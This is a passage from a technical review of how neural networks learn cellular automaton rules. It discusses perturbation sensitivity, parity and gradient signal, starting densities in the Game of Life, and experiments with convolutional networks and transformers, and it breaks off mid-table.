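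Linear rules multiply the state of each cell in the neighbourhood by a fixed whole number, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by the number of states. With two states, this is the XOR of a chosen set of those cells. There are only 8 linear elementary rules and 32 with two states and radius 2. The sensitivity of a two-state linear rule is the fraction of the neighbourhood in the chosen set, so an experimenter can set it exactly.

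Threshold rules compare a sum of cell values with a cut-off. Rule 232, for example, outputs 1 when at least two of the three cells are 1. Under threshold rules, similar patterns usually produce the same output, and the value of a single cell often helps predict it.

Selecting rules by a complexity measure can unintentionally change the mix of rule families. Lžičař's training set is about 24% totalistic and 0.6% linear. For the hardest test set, he selected cases with high lambda, high cell entropy and low coverage, which means that the given examples show fewer of the patterns in the test row. That set is 86.8% totalistic and 9.4% linear. A lower score on it could therefore be due to greater complexity, lower coverage or the different mix of families.

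### Building large rules from small ones

Rule tables quickly become impractical as the neighbourhood grows. Disselhoff and Wand calculate that the table for a single binary rule on a 7-by-7 block would take up 70 terabytes. They instead applied a 3-by-3 rule three times, so that each cell's new state depends on a 7-by-7 block but the table has only 512 entries. In one dimension, two steps of Rule 90 equal one step of a radius-2 rule that sets each cell to the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right.

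This method can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible large rules. Two steps of an elementary rule can produce at most 256 of the 4.3 billion rules with two states and radius 2. The rules produced this way all have a short description and can be computed in stages, which suits a network with several layers.

Repetition also changes sensitivity, by an amount that depends on the small rule. Rule 128 outputs 1 only when all three cells are 1, so its sensitivity is 1/4. After two steps, all five cells must be 1, and the sensitivity falls to 1/16. Rules 90 and 30 both have a sensitivity of 2/3 for one step, which falls to 2/5 for Rule 90 and 3/5 for Rule 30 after two. Rule 90's sensitivity falls only because the neighbourhood grows from three cells to five while the output still depends on two of them. Multiplying sensitivity by the size of the neighbourhood gives the average number of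 cells whose flip would change the output. This number stays at 2 for Rule 90 but rises from 2 to 3 for Rule 30. Two rules with the same sensitivity for one step can therefore pose different problems when a network has to predict two steps.

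## Which rules do networks find hard to learn?

Disselhoff and Wand tested whether perturbation sensitivity predicts how hard a rule is to learn. They drew 2,880 random outer totalistic rules and trained a separate network on each to predict a grid two steps ahead, then did the same for three steps. Each network had one module per step, with 3-by-3 filters. The modules did not share weights, because sharing would have favoured solutions that repeat one simple rule.

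Every network received 2,048 batches of new grids. When a rule was applied for three steps, these batches contained at most 2^25 examples. The 7-by-7 block that determines a cell has 2^49 possible patterns, so a network received at most one in 17 million of them. Networks soon reached a low error on rules with low sensitivity, measured over all the steps together. The number of examples needed for a given error rose roughly exponentially with sensitivity, and learning became much harder above a sensitivity of about 0.3. The networks did not get good results on the most sensitive rules within the 2,048 batches.

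The pattern was similar but less smooth for 3-by-3 rules that were not outer totalistic, which needed far more examples. A calculation suggests that most such rules have a two-step sensitivity above 0.3, in the range that is hard to learn. Suppose a coin toss sets each entry in the rule table. Flipping one cell then has a 1/2 chance of changing each of the one to nine intermediate cells that depend on it. If any of those change, the output has a 1/2 chance of changing. Averaging over the 25 cells of the block gives a two-step sensitivity of about 0.40.

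The figure of 0.3 depends on how many training examples the networks are allowed. In another experiment, Disselhoff and Wand allowed up to 2^26 examples, 128 times as many as in the two-step runs above, and networks learned two-step rules almost without error. Error still rose with sensitivity at every number of steps from two to six.

Part of this relation could arise without any learning. Every flip that changes the output connects a pattern with the rarer output to one with the more common output, so if the rarer output fills a share q of the table, the sensitivity is at most 2q. A network that always gives the more common output is wrong in a share q of cases. Its error is therefore at least 15% for a rule with sensitivity 0.3, but can be as low as 5% for one with sensitivity 0.1. Disselhoff and Wand report raw error rates, which don't correct for this. But the effect can't explain the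 whole relation, since sensitive two-step rules took longer to learn even though the networks eventually got them almost entirely right.

How hard a rule is to learn also depends on the network. When Disselhoff and Wand replaced the two stacked modules with a single module that had a 5-by-5 filter, performance fell, and error depended less on sensitivity. The stack mirrors the way the experimenters built the two-step rules. The single module may be unable to represent such a rule, so its errors may partly reflect that limit.

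### How many cells act together

*Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata* found that the number of parts networks had to consider together predicted what they learned with surprising accuracy, while physical principles such as locality could not fully explain it. The paper hypothesises that long-running dynamical processes might naturally keep this number low.

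An identity from the mathematics of binary functions connects this finding with sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use it to relate two ways of describing what transformers prefer. Write +1 for state 0 and −1 for state 1, so that the XOR of several cells becomes their product. Every two-state rule is then a unique weighted sum of products, with one product for each group of cells. For Rule 30, with cells l, c and r,

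next state = ½(−l + lc + lr + lcr).

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so they describe how the rule divides among groups of different sizes. The average group size, weighted by these squares, equals the average number of cells whose flip changes the output. Dividing this number by the number of cells the rule reads gives the perturbation sensitivity.

| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | Average group size |
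|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 (majority) | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 110 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 11/16 | 1/16 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Rules 30 and 90 have the same average, but a quarter of Rule 30's weight lies in a single cell, which a learner can pick up first. In Rule 90, no single cell helps predict the output, so the learner has to combine two. The average can therefore hide what matters most at the start of training. Rule 110, the easiest rule for So and colleagues' transformers, also has some of its weight in single cells.

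The same sensitivity also corresponds to a larger group in a larger neighbourhood. A sensitivity of 0.3 means an average group of 7.5 cells in a 5-by-5 block but 14.7 cells in a 7-by-7 block. If group size alone determined difficulty, the three-step rules of Disselhoff and Wand should have become hard at a much lower sensitivity than the two-step rules. They did not, but the networks trained on three-step rules also received up to 64 times as many examples and had an extra module, so the experiment cannot show which measure better predicts difficulty.

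### Telling automaton images from shuffled ones

Lei and colleagues had networks classify images as either an automaton's output or a shuffled control, rather than predict cells. To make the images, they ran one-dimensional automata from random starting rows of 224 cells and stacked the successive rows into squares. They made a control for each image by shuffling all its pixels, which keeps the number of cells in each state but destroys the relations between them.

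Lei and colleagues used three well-known convolutional networks for image recognition, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, already trained on photographs. They adjusted only the final layers in one version of the training and all the layers in the other. For each rule, the training set had 4,000 images and 4,000 controls. They rescaled the errors so that 0% means perfect classification and 100% means guessing.

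All three networks did worse as rules gained states or neighbours. Their results fell close to a single sigmoid curve when plotted against S, the logarithm of the number of table entries. The networks began to fail as S approached 10, or about 14 cells with two states or between five and six cells with six states. Training all the layers moved the drop in performance to larger S and made it sharper, so some of the limit must come from features the networks had learned on photographs.

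Lei and colleagues describe this as a transition from a learnable to an unlearnable phase. However, success at the task does not show that a network has learned the rule, because any reliable relation between nearby cells is enough to reject a shuffled image. In a Rule 30 image, for example, a cell usually differs from the one above and to the left of it. A network that detected only this relation would reject shuffled images very well, but it would mispredict about a quarter of the cells in the next row.

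That approach doesn't work for parity rules. With a random starting row, any three of the four cells formed by a Rule 150 neighbourhood and the cell below it look like independent coin tosses, and the regularity appears only when all four are considered together. Lei and colleagues tested VGG19 on every elementary rule, using images of 50 by 50 cells. When all its layers were trained, it classified the images perfectly for all 256 rules, so it must have detected some relation among several cells even for Rule 150. When only the final layers were trained, its accuracy was slightly below 100% on four rules that can produce chaotic patterns.

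Networks may also fail at large S because bigger tables get fewer examples per entry. The 4,000 training images contain about 200 million applications of the rule, or roughly 9,000 per entry at S = 10 but only three at S = 18. Even three would be enough for a simple procedure that was given the cells to read and recorded the state that followed each pattern. If all patterns were about equally common, its record would cover 95% of them. It could then easily recognise a shuffled image, because at least half the cells in such an image would typically break the rule. Lei and colleagues also report that their datasets seemed large enough for any rule that the networks could learn. The data therefore contained enough information for the task, though a network might need more examples than this procedure to learn it.

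*A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019) tested ResNet-18 on a related task, detecting faint patterns, and compared it with an ideal observer, which performs as well as possible. On patterns from four class 3 rules, including Rule 30, the ideal observer was three times as sensitive as the network. The network also fell short when the experimenters scrambled the pixels of a regular wave pattern, although scrambling did not affect the ideal observer's sensitivity. Irregular texture may therefore be difficult for such a network whether or not an automaton produced it.

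The strength of the simple signals may be what changes most with S in these experiments. In a random table for 14 two-state cells, knowing the state of one cell typically changes the chance of a 1 by less than one percentage point. In Rule 30, knowing the left cell changes it by 50 points. A random table also spreads its weight evenly over all groups of cells, so the average group contains seven of the 14. Large S is therefore accompanied by both weak simple signals and large groups.

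A majority rule that reads 15 cells has a large table (S = 10.4), yet each cell still changes the chance of a 1 by 21 percentage points. Lei and colleagues drew their rules at random, so they almost never tested rules like this. Their results show that typical rules with large tables are hard for these networks, but not that the size of the table is the cause.

### A preference for the easier pattern

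Lei and colleagues also asked what a network learns when it could solve the task using more than one part of an image. They generated the left and right sides with different rules, pairing rules of low S with rules of high S in varying combinations. In the controls, they shuffled each side separately, so a network could classify an image by recognising either rule.

GoogleNet's accuracy depended mostly on the rule with lower S, whichever side that rule was on, even when it filled only a fifth of the image. When both rules were moderately difficult, the network did worse than it would have on the easier one alone. VGG19 and ResNet18 behaved similarly.

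Lei and colleagues also shuffled everything outside a central square of the image. With elementary rules, GoogleNet's performance held up until the square had almost disappeared. It needed a larger intact area for the harder rules at S = 7.62. It could still learn these from whole images, but its performance worsened steadily as the square shrank.

This tendency to rely on easy features that predict the answer is known as shortcut learning. Lei and colleagues call it unavoidable in convolutional networks, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Both sides of an image always predicted the same answer, so a network could fit the training data without learning the harder rule. Accuracy alone also can't show that a network ignored one side. To test that, an experimenter has to make the two sides predict different answers or randomise one of them.

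In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran such a test with handwritten digits. Each image contained a digit and a band of colour, and during training both indicated the correct value. In one test set only the digit still did, and in the other only the colour. The researchers used fully connected networks and multiplied the input to each activation function, the nonlinear part of a unit, by a fixed number. When that number was small, the networks relied on colour. At intermediate values they learned the digits better, and at large values their accuracy on digits fell again. At least in these small networks, changing the number could change how much they preferred the easy feature, colour.

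An experiment by Lei and colleagues also fits the idea of a shortcut, though less directly. They divided images into quarters, leaving one quarter intact and shuffling the rows, columns or both in the others. They then used attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's decision. When the quarters' positions varied between images, most of these methods indicated that a VGG19 network with only its final layers retrained relied mainly on the intact quarter. The network may have ignored the partial patterns in the other quarters, but some of the methods were unreliable, and one did no better than chance.

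### Simple functions before training

A network can be biased towards simple functions before it is trained on any data. Teney and colleagues gave networks random weights, calculated their outputs over a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Their measures included how rapidly the output varied across the grid and how much a standard algorithm could compress the output.

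Fully connected networks with randomly sampled weights and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions. Greater depth and larger weights made hardly any difference. These networks can also represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is unlikely to produce. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues had earlier studied this bias in ReLU networks, measuring simplicity by compressibility.

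Not all networks are biased towards simple functions. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the networks' functions became much more complicated as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed all the networks towards simplicity. Multiplying internal signals together had the opposite effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards functions that vary slowly or rapidly, and with random weights its outputs looked like noise. Training could fit it to data, but it was useless for predicting new cases.

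The preference persisted after training. In one task, a network had to judge from several integers whether their sum left a small or large remainder after division by M. A smaller M makes the correct answer alternate faster as the sum increases, which brings the task closer to parity. A ReLU network generalised when M was 10, but when M was 7 or 4 it fitted the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the experimenters had tuned the scale of the activations. Ahmed likewise found that polynomial activation functions made the Game of Life much easier to learn. How hard a rule is to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the rule.

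For transformers, the bias towards insensitive functions has a mathematical basis. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes its output. The weight settings that compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs therefore have zero volume in weight space.

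Random transformers favour simple functions more than the number of such functions alone would explain. If coin tosses determined every output, about 37% of functions on long inputs would have no insensitive input, but for random transformers that share is zero. The bias persisted when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers. The networks learned majority reliably, but when trained on parity they did not reach the correct sensitivities.

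This theorem does not show which automaton rules are hard to learn. It also applies to the function that copies the first cell of a row, since flipping that cell always changes the output. Transformers easily learned this function at moderate lengths, so the theorem describes a limit for very long inputs that may not matter in an experiment with rows of 20 cells.

Hahn and Rofin explain why sensitive functions are fragile in a transformer. Attention averages over many positions, so in a long row each cell normally has little influence on the result. For one flipped cell to change the result, the network needs large weights or must use layer normalisation, which divides a set of internal values by their spread. If the spread is tiny, the division greatly magnifies a small difference, but a slight change to the weights can increase the spread and remove the effect. On long inputs, a setting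 of the weights that computes parity is therefore isolated among settings that compute much less sensitive functions.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with this account. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and added small random changes to the weights of those that succeeded. For parity, the damage grew steadily with input length, while for majority and for copying the first bit it was far smaller and hardly grew. In another experiment, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. On the full set of inputs, the networks computed functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger when they had seen fewer examples.

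These results concern where solutions lie, and Hahn and Rofin stress that they do not describe how training proceeds. Also, the sensitivity of a rule that reads three cells does not depend on the length of the row, and transformers can learn parities of a few selected bits well. Even a small parity rule can still be slow to learn because of the signal that training receives.

### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to follow

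Gradient descent changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Let p(x) be a network's output for pattern x, and y(x) the correct output, written as +1 or −1. With a squared-error loss, the derivative with respect to a weight is the average over all patterns of

2[p(x) − y(x)]g(x),

where g(x) is the effect of that weight on the output. The rule enters only through the average of y(x)g(x). If this average is zero, the expected change to the weight is the same as if coin tosses had supplied the correct answers.

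Suppose the rule is Rule 150, all patterns are equally common, and g depends only on the left and centre cells. When both cells are 1, the pattern is either 111, which gives 1, or 110, which gives 0. The two patterns have the same g but opposite signs of y, so their contributions cancel. The same happens for the other three combinations of these cells, and for any other choice of two cells. A weight that responds to only one or two cells therefore gets no signal about the rule. Under Rule 30, however, the left cell alone is informative, so a weight that responds only to that cell gets a signal immediately.

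A network can still learn Rule 150 by training, because a typical unit computes a nonlinear function of all three cells. For example, a unit that is active when at least two cells are 1 gives the opposite of Rule 150's output for six of the eight patterns, so a network that reversed that unit's output would already be right 75% of the time.

This kind of luck becomes rare for larger parity rules. There are 2^m parity rules on m cells, counting the one that reads no cells, and any two of them agree on exactly half the patterns. As a result, the squared averages of y(x)g(x) for all these rules add up to the average of g(x)², so each rule's share averages 1/2^m. That is one in 8 for three cells, one in 512 for a 3-by-3 block, and one in 34 million for a 5-by-5 block. Training estimates the gradient from a limited batch of examples, so random variation between batches soon swamps a signal that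 small.

This is an average over parity rules, and some networks are biased towards a particular one. A unit with equal weights on 25 cells that is active when at least 13 of them are 1 matches either parity or its opposite in 58% of patterns. Random weights in a fully connected network are very unlikely to be this close to equal, but a transformer applies the same weights at every position and can start with nearly uniform attention. That may help explain how 39 of Hahn and Rofin's training runs learned the parity of 25 bits. In those runs, the loss fell suddenly when the solution became most sensitive to changes in the weights.

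Parity is much easier to learn when the network writes out intermediate answers. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new answer is the XOR of the previous answer and the next bit, so the network never has to combine more than two values at once. Its solutions were hardly more fragile with inputs of about 300 bits than with short ones.

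## How do the initial conditions change what a network learns?

The argument that Rule 150 gives no signal to a weight that responds to one or two cells assumes that all neighbourhood patterns are equally common, which depends on the starting rows. If each cell is independently 1 with probability p (the density), the pattern 111 has probability p³ and 000 has (1 − p)³. At p = 0.5, both are 1/8. At p = 0.1, 73% of neighbourhoods are 000 and 0.1% are 111. Rules 0 and 128 differ only in their output for 111, so a network that had learned Rule 0 would get 99.9% of cells right under Rule 128 at this density.

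The density controls the mix of neighbourhoods only in the first row, and the rule then changes it. From random rows with p = 0.5, Rule 128 leaves one cell in eight alive after one step and one in 32 after two, so later rows contain few neighbourhoods other than 000.

The width of the ring also matters. Two steps of Rule 90 give the XOR of the cells two places to the left and right, because the cell itself enters twice and cancels. By the same argument, four steps give the XOR of the cells four places away on each side, and eight steps give the XOR of the cells eight places away. On a ring of 16 cells, the cell eight places to the left is also the cell eight places to the right. The XOR of a bit with itself is 0, so every starting row becomes all zeros after eight steps.

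Wolfram's *Additive cellular automata* represents the cells of an additive rule as the coefficients of a polynomial in x. Each step of Rule 90 multiplies the polynomial by x + 1/x and reduces the coefficients modulo 2. For a ring with an odd number of cells, the method also gives a number that the repetition period must divide, which is 15 for 17 cells. A pattern that dies out on 16 cells can repeat for ever on 17, so a network trained on long runs would get mostly trivial examples from the 16-cell ring.

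### The same starting rows under three rules

When So and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the score table for aligning two short sequences, the models unexpectedly reached high accuracy in the fewest updates with a training set of intermediate size. To look for the cause, the researchers studied how the number of starting rows affects learning in their comparison of Rules 110, 90 and 150 on rows of 20 cells.

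The six-layer transformer's answer counted as correct only if it predicted all 160 cells of the next eight rows correctly. For each rule and training set size, So and colleagues drew three sets of starting rows and trained three networks on each set.

The networks learned Rule 110 easily. Adding data reduced the number of updates needed at first, but then made little difference. Under Rule 150, the networks fitted small training sets but rarely predicted new rows correctly, and they could not fit large training sets within the 50,000 updates allowed.

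Rule 90 fell in between. With few starting rows, the networks fitted the training data long before they could predict new cases, a delay researchers call grokking. With more rows, accuracy on training and validation data rose almost together, but both took more updates to rise as the training set grew. Each update used 320 examples, and in the alignment task, larger sets needed more updates but fewer passes through the data.

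### Why more data can slow learning

So and colleagues explain the slowdown in terms of lower-order signals, which let a learner predict something about the output from fewer cells than the rule reads. Over all possible starting rows, neither neighbour alone helps to predict the output of Rule 90. In a limited sample, though, chance creates slight correlations. For example, a particular cell's next state might match its left neighbour's current state in 53% of the training examples. A network can use such correlations to lower its loss before it has learned to combine two cells. A larger training set represents the rule better, but its chance correlations are weaker, so they help the network less at the start of training.

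To test this, So and colleagues trained networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. There are 131,784 such rows, about an eighth of all rows of 20 cells. About 68% of their cells are 1, so the right neighbour is usually 1 and the next state is usually the opposite of the left neighbour. A learner that looked only at the left neighbour would get 68% of the first new row right, compared with 50% on uniform rows. For this step G1 is 0.093, almost the same as the 0.094 of Rule 110 on uniform rows. With large training sets, networks trained on the biased rows reached 98% accuracy in substantially fewer updates than networks trained on uniform rows. Both groups were validated on uniform rows, so the networks trained on biased rows had not merely learned those rows.

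This experiment shows that a strong, deliberate signal helps, but accidental signals are much weaker. By a standard estimate, chance correlations in 2,000 random rows carry roughly a thousandth of a bit of information at a given cell, about a hundredth of the deliberate signal. Restricting the rows also changed other properties of the input.

A second experiment looked at the accidental links themselves. On a ring of 20 cells, four starting rows lead to the same next row under Rule 90. Flipping all the cells, all the even ones or all the odd ones has no effect, because each output compares two even cells or two odd cells. So and colleagues used this to build two training sets of 2,000 starting rows with the same answers. In the balanced set, every row was paired with the row that has all 20 cells flipped. Each cell was then 0 once and 1 once for the same answer, so no single cell helped to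 predict the first step. For the random set, they picked two of the four possible starting rows for each answer at random. Over nine runs on each set, networks took longer on average to fit the balanced one.

That supports the explanation, but So and colleagues measured only how fast the networks fitted the training data, not how well they predicted new rows. Balancing also made rows with the same answer less alike. Two such rows always differed in all 20 cells in the balanced set, while about two thirds of such pairs in the random set differed in only ten. Similar inputs that share an answer may be easier for networks to fit.

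The difficulty of memorising examples may also contribute. In the alignment task, So and colleagues added four random bits to each answer, which a network could only memorise. Networks took longer to memorise these bits as the training set grew.

### Another explanation for the small-data advantage

The idea that biased inputs help has theoretical support. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove that a small random shift in the average of the inputs makes some otherwise hard functions much easier to learn. Their results cover a class of binary functions that depend on only a few inputs.

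But Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found an advantage of small training sets that such biases do not explain. In one task, a small fully connected network had to learn the parity of six chosen bits out of 20. It took 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but more than 2,000 when each step used all of the roughly one million possible inputs. The advantage remained when Liu and colleagues balanced the small set so that no single bit was linked to the answer. It also appeared when the network first trained on a small set with random answers, which contain no information about the rule.

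Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to how fast the weights in each layer grow relative to the other. Chance imbalances in a small sample make the output layer's weights grow quickly. This increases the updates to the first layer, which must select the six relevant bits. When the researchers set the initial weights or the learning rate separately for each layer, the small set's advantage shrank or disappeared.

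Each explanation could be right for its own task. When 68% of the inputs are 1, the covariance between a single input and the answer is more than 60 times as large for Rule 90, the XOR of two cells, as for the parity of six. Accidental correlations should therefore help far more with Rule 90. Because So and colleagues kept their training settings fixed, their results don't show whether layer growth also plays a part there.

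### Density in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, the density determines how many births and survivals a network trains on. Suppose each cell is alive with probability p. A cell is alive after one step in two cases:

- Exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, whatever its own state. There are 56 ways to choose them, so the probability is 56p³(1 − p)⁵.
- The cell is alive and exactly two neighbours are. There are 28 ways to choose them, so the probability is p × 28p²(1 − p)⁶ = 28p³(1 − p)⁶.

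The total is 28p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵. The table compares four densities with a mixture in which each board has its own density, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Density of the starting board | Cells with fewer than two live neighbours | Cells alive after one step | Cells that are alive with all eight neighbours alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 4.8% | one in a billion |
| 0.38 | 13% | 37% | 0.02% |
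| 0.5 | 3.5% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | under 0.0001% | 0.04% | 39% |
| Mixture from 0 to 1 | 22% | 14% | 10% |

In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained very small convolutional networks on boards of one density at a time. At a density of 0.35, 14% of the smallest networks learned the rule, about twice the share at 0.40 and three times the share at 0.30. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the true optimum is near 0.38, where the largest share of cells is alive after one step. They reason that if most cells die, the average gradient drives a network towards predicting that every cell will be dead.

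The formula peaks at 0.364 rather than 0.38 because it leaves out the effect of the board's edges. Springer and Kenyon treated everything outside their 32-by-32 boards as dead. Of the 1,024 cells, the 124 on the edge have only three or five neighbours on the board, so they need a higher density to have two or three live neighbours. Including these cells moves the peak to 0.379.

The calculation confirms where the peak is but casts doubt on the hypothesis. On these boards, 36.0% of cells are alive one step after a start at a density of 0.35, and 36.2% after a start at 0.40. The difference is small and favours 0.40, so it can't explain why twice as many networks succeeded at 0.35. Either some other property of the boards matters or chance exaggerated the gap in success.

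Ahmed tried initial densities from 0.05 to 0.95 on a torus, with 16 runs for each setting. Too few ReLU networks succeeded to confirm or refute an optimum at 0.38. Slightly wider ReLU networks did best at both 0.40 and 0.60, with five successes each, although a step from 0.60 leaves less than half as many cells alive as a step from 0.40. The smallest networks with a polynomial activation succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities, but three runs failed at 0.30 and one at 0.35, close to the supposed optimum. Networks with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, did best at about 0.50. The best density therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the rule.

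Every network failed at an initial live-cell density of 0.95. From that density, only about one cell in 65,000 is alive after one step. Each batch of eight boards had 8,192 cells in total, so in most batches a network could get a perfect score by predicting that every cell was dead.

A larger network can also learn a rule that works only at some densities. *LifeGPT* (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024) trained a 12-layer transformer on 10,000 boards with a density of 0.5. The transformer predicted more than 99.5% of cells correctly on boards with densities above about 0.4, but fell below 80% on some boards between 0.1 and 0.3. At a density of 0.2, predicting that every cell is dead scores 79%. The transformer's accuracy recovered below 0.1, but the same all-dead prediction scores over 95% there, so the recovery is not evidence that the network had learned the rule.

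When Berkovich and Buehler trained on a mixture of densities from 0 to 1, the transformer was almost perfect at every density. This version also used a masking technique that the first version did not, so the training densities may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

Berkovich and Buehler suspect that the first network saw too few births, which require exactly three live neighbours, but births account for 11% of cells at a density of 0.5. Only 3.5% of cells at that density have fewer than two live neighbours, compared with half at a density of 0.2. Crowded neighbourhoods are also scarce at 0.5, but a network can extrapolate to them because a cell with seven live neighbours ends up dead, just like one with five. Extrapolating from three live neighbours down to one gives the wrong answer, because a cell with three ends up alive and a cell with one ends up dead.

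### Boards designed by hand

An experimenter can also choose the patterns directly. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, drew a 32-by-32 board with patterns they considered important for the Game of Life. They reflected it horizontally and vertically to make a 64-by-64 board. Each neighbourhood therefore appears in up to four orientations, which should encourage a network to ignore where the live neighbours are.

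Bibin and Dereventsov trained minimal convolutional networks either repeatedly on this one board or on a new random board of density 0.38 at each iteration. They compared ten training algorithms and two activation functions, with 100 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if the network made no mistakes on 100 random test boards.

For one-step predictions with the tanh activation, the designed board raised the success rate for eight of the ten algorithms and lowered it for two. With ReLU it helped all ten, though often only slightly. The designed board also often increased the number of passes a successful run needed. The gains were larger for two-step predictions. With the Adam algorithm and tanh, the success rate rose from 44% to 81% when the network applied the same weights twice, and from 15% to 68% when each step had its own weights. With ReLU and separate weights, however, Adam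 succeeded in only 2% of runs on either kind of board. No network learned to predict three or more steps.

The designed board differed from the random ones in its patterns and symmetry, and it was also reused throughout training. Liu and colleagues found that repetition alone can speed up learning in their tasks, so the gains may not come from the design. Training on a single random board, with and without reflections, would separate these effects.

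### What random starts leave untested

A uniform random start makes every board equally likely, but organised structures are rare among them. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid in the Game of Life. It has 16 forms, counting its phases and directions. On a random 32-by-32 torus with a density of 0.5, a glider surrounded by a ring of dead cells appears in only about one in 2,000 boards. Mixing densities does not make such boards common, because live cells on a sparse random board are usually scattered.

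When Berkovich and Buehler fed their better transformer's predictions back into it for many steps, it eventually made mistakes on three of ten test boards, including one that started from a glider and one from the r-pentomino, a five-cell pattern that grows for a long time. The errors tended to occur when most of the board was empty and a few small clusters lay near its edges.

*The Geometry of Logic* (2026) varied the arrangement of live cells more systematically. It trained a transformer on ten pairs of 6-by-6 boards and on shifted, rotated and reflected copies of them. The network predicted 80.5% of ordinary test boards without error. This fell to 69.1% on boards where fewer live cells touched each other than in any training board, although the result varied by about 13 points between training runs.

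Training data can also lack states that arise only after many steps. *Algebraic properties of cellular automata* (1984) explains that automata on finite grids are usually irreversible and end in cycles. Different rows can produce the same next row, so some rows can occur only as starting rows. Under Rule 90 on a ring of 20 cells, only one row in 16 can still occur after two steps. If the starting rows are drawn uniformly at random, all eight neighbourhood patterns remain equally common in these rows, so counting patterns would not reveal the change.

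*Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) compared the Game of Life with 100 other rules and found that random boards that start half full thin out unusually far under the Game of Life's rule. The starting density can affect later boards. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026) measured the disorder and structure of boards over time. Boards that started at densities of 0.3 and 0.5 followed a well-defined curve, while those that started at 0.1 behaved differently.

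How much these gaps matter depends on the network. A convolutional network whose output depends only on a 3-by-3 block can handle any board once it gives the right output for all 512 possible blocks. A transformer receives the whole board, so its prediction for one cell can depend on irrelevant cells far away, and testing it on random boards may not expose this. Ahmed's validation set contained boards that had already evolved for some time, as well as hand-picked gliders, oscillators and patterns that never change. Such a test is especially useful for networks that are not local by design.

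## Why do convolutional networks fail to learn rules they can represent?

Missing neighbourhood patterns also limited one of the earliest experiments on networks and automata. In *Learning Cellular Automaton Dynamics with Neural Networks*, Wulff and Hertz (1992) trained a network on the history of one automaton and tested how much of the rule it had recovered. The network had one unit per cell, and each unit received only the states in that cell's neighbourhood. A second-order unit uses products of two inputs, and a third-order unit also uses products of three. Wulff and Hertz used third-order units for the elementary automata because second-order units can represent every elementary rule except Rule 150 and its opposite, Rule 105.

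They distinguished three levels of success:

- **Learning the rule:** the network is right from any starting row.
- **Learning the dynamics:** the network is right for any starting row, but only after the automaton has settled into its long-run behaviour.
- **Continuing the history:** the network is right only about what follows the particular history it trained on.

Wulff and Hertz used nine chaotic elementary automata on a ring of 60 cells. Each training history was 1,000 steps long and began 100 steps after a random start. For the Game of Life, they used a 60-by-60 grid. In one version of the experiment, all units shared weights, as in a convolutional network. In the other, each unit had its own weights and learned only from its own cell.

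| Level | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 4 of the 9 chaotic rules, and the Game of Life | None |
| Dynamics | All 9 chaotic rules | Rule 22 only |
| Continuing the history | All 9 chaotic rules | All 9 chaotic rules, but not the Game of Life |

Networks with shared weights could learn the dynamics of any of the nine rules from ten steps of history. They also learned the full tables of Rules 22, 54 and 90, but not those of Rules 126 and 182. Wulff and Hertz concluded that every neighbourhood pattern keeps occurring somewhere under the rules whose full tables can be learned.

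The rule tables support this. Rule 18 never produces three adjacent 1s. Under Rule 146, three adjacent 1s require five in the row before and seven in the row before that, so on a ring of 60 cells they vanish within 30 steps unless every cell started as 1. The two rules differ only in their output for 111, so once 111 is gone they behave identically and no learner could tell them apart. Rules 122 and 126 differ only in their output for 010, which disappears under both from almost any random start. Rule 182 is Rule 146 with 0s and 1s swapped, so it loses 000. In total, five rules lose a pattern, which matches the number of failures.

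Testing a network on later steps of the history it was trained on can be a very weak test. Under Rules 90 and 150, a ring of 60 cells repeats every 60 steps after the first few, so every row in the 100 test steps had already appeared in training. The failure on the Game of Life with separate weights is more informative. With shared weights, second-order units learned the same rule from almost any stretch of its history.

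### From a rule table to a network

Sharing weights clearly helps. In Gilpin's simplest construction for representing an automaton as a convolutional network, each neighbourhood pattern that leads to a 1 has its own filter, so Rule 110 needs five. Each filter has a weight of 1 where its pattern has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0. Its bias is 1 minus the number of 1s in the pattern.

| Pattern | Weights | Constant |
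|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1, 1, −1 | −1 |
| 101 | 1, −1, 1 | −1 |
| 011 | −1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| 010 | −1, 1, −1 | 0 |
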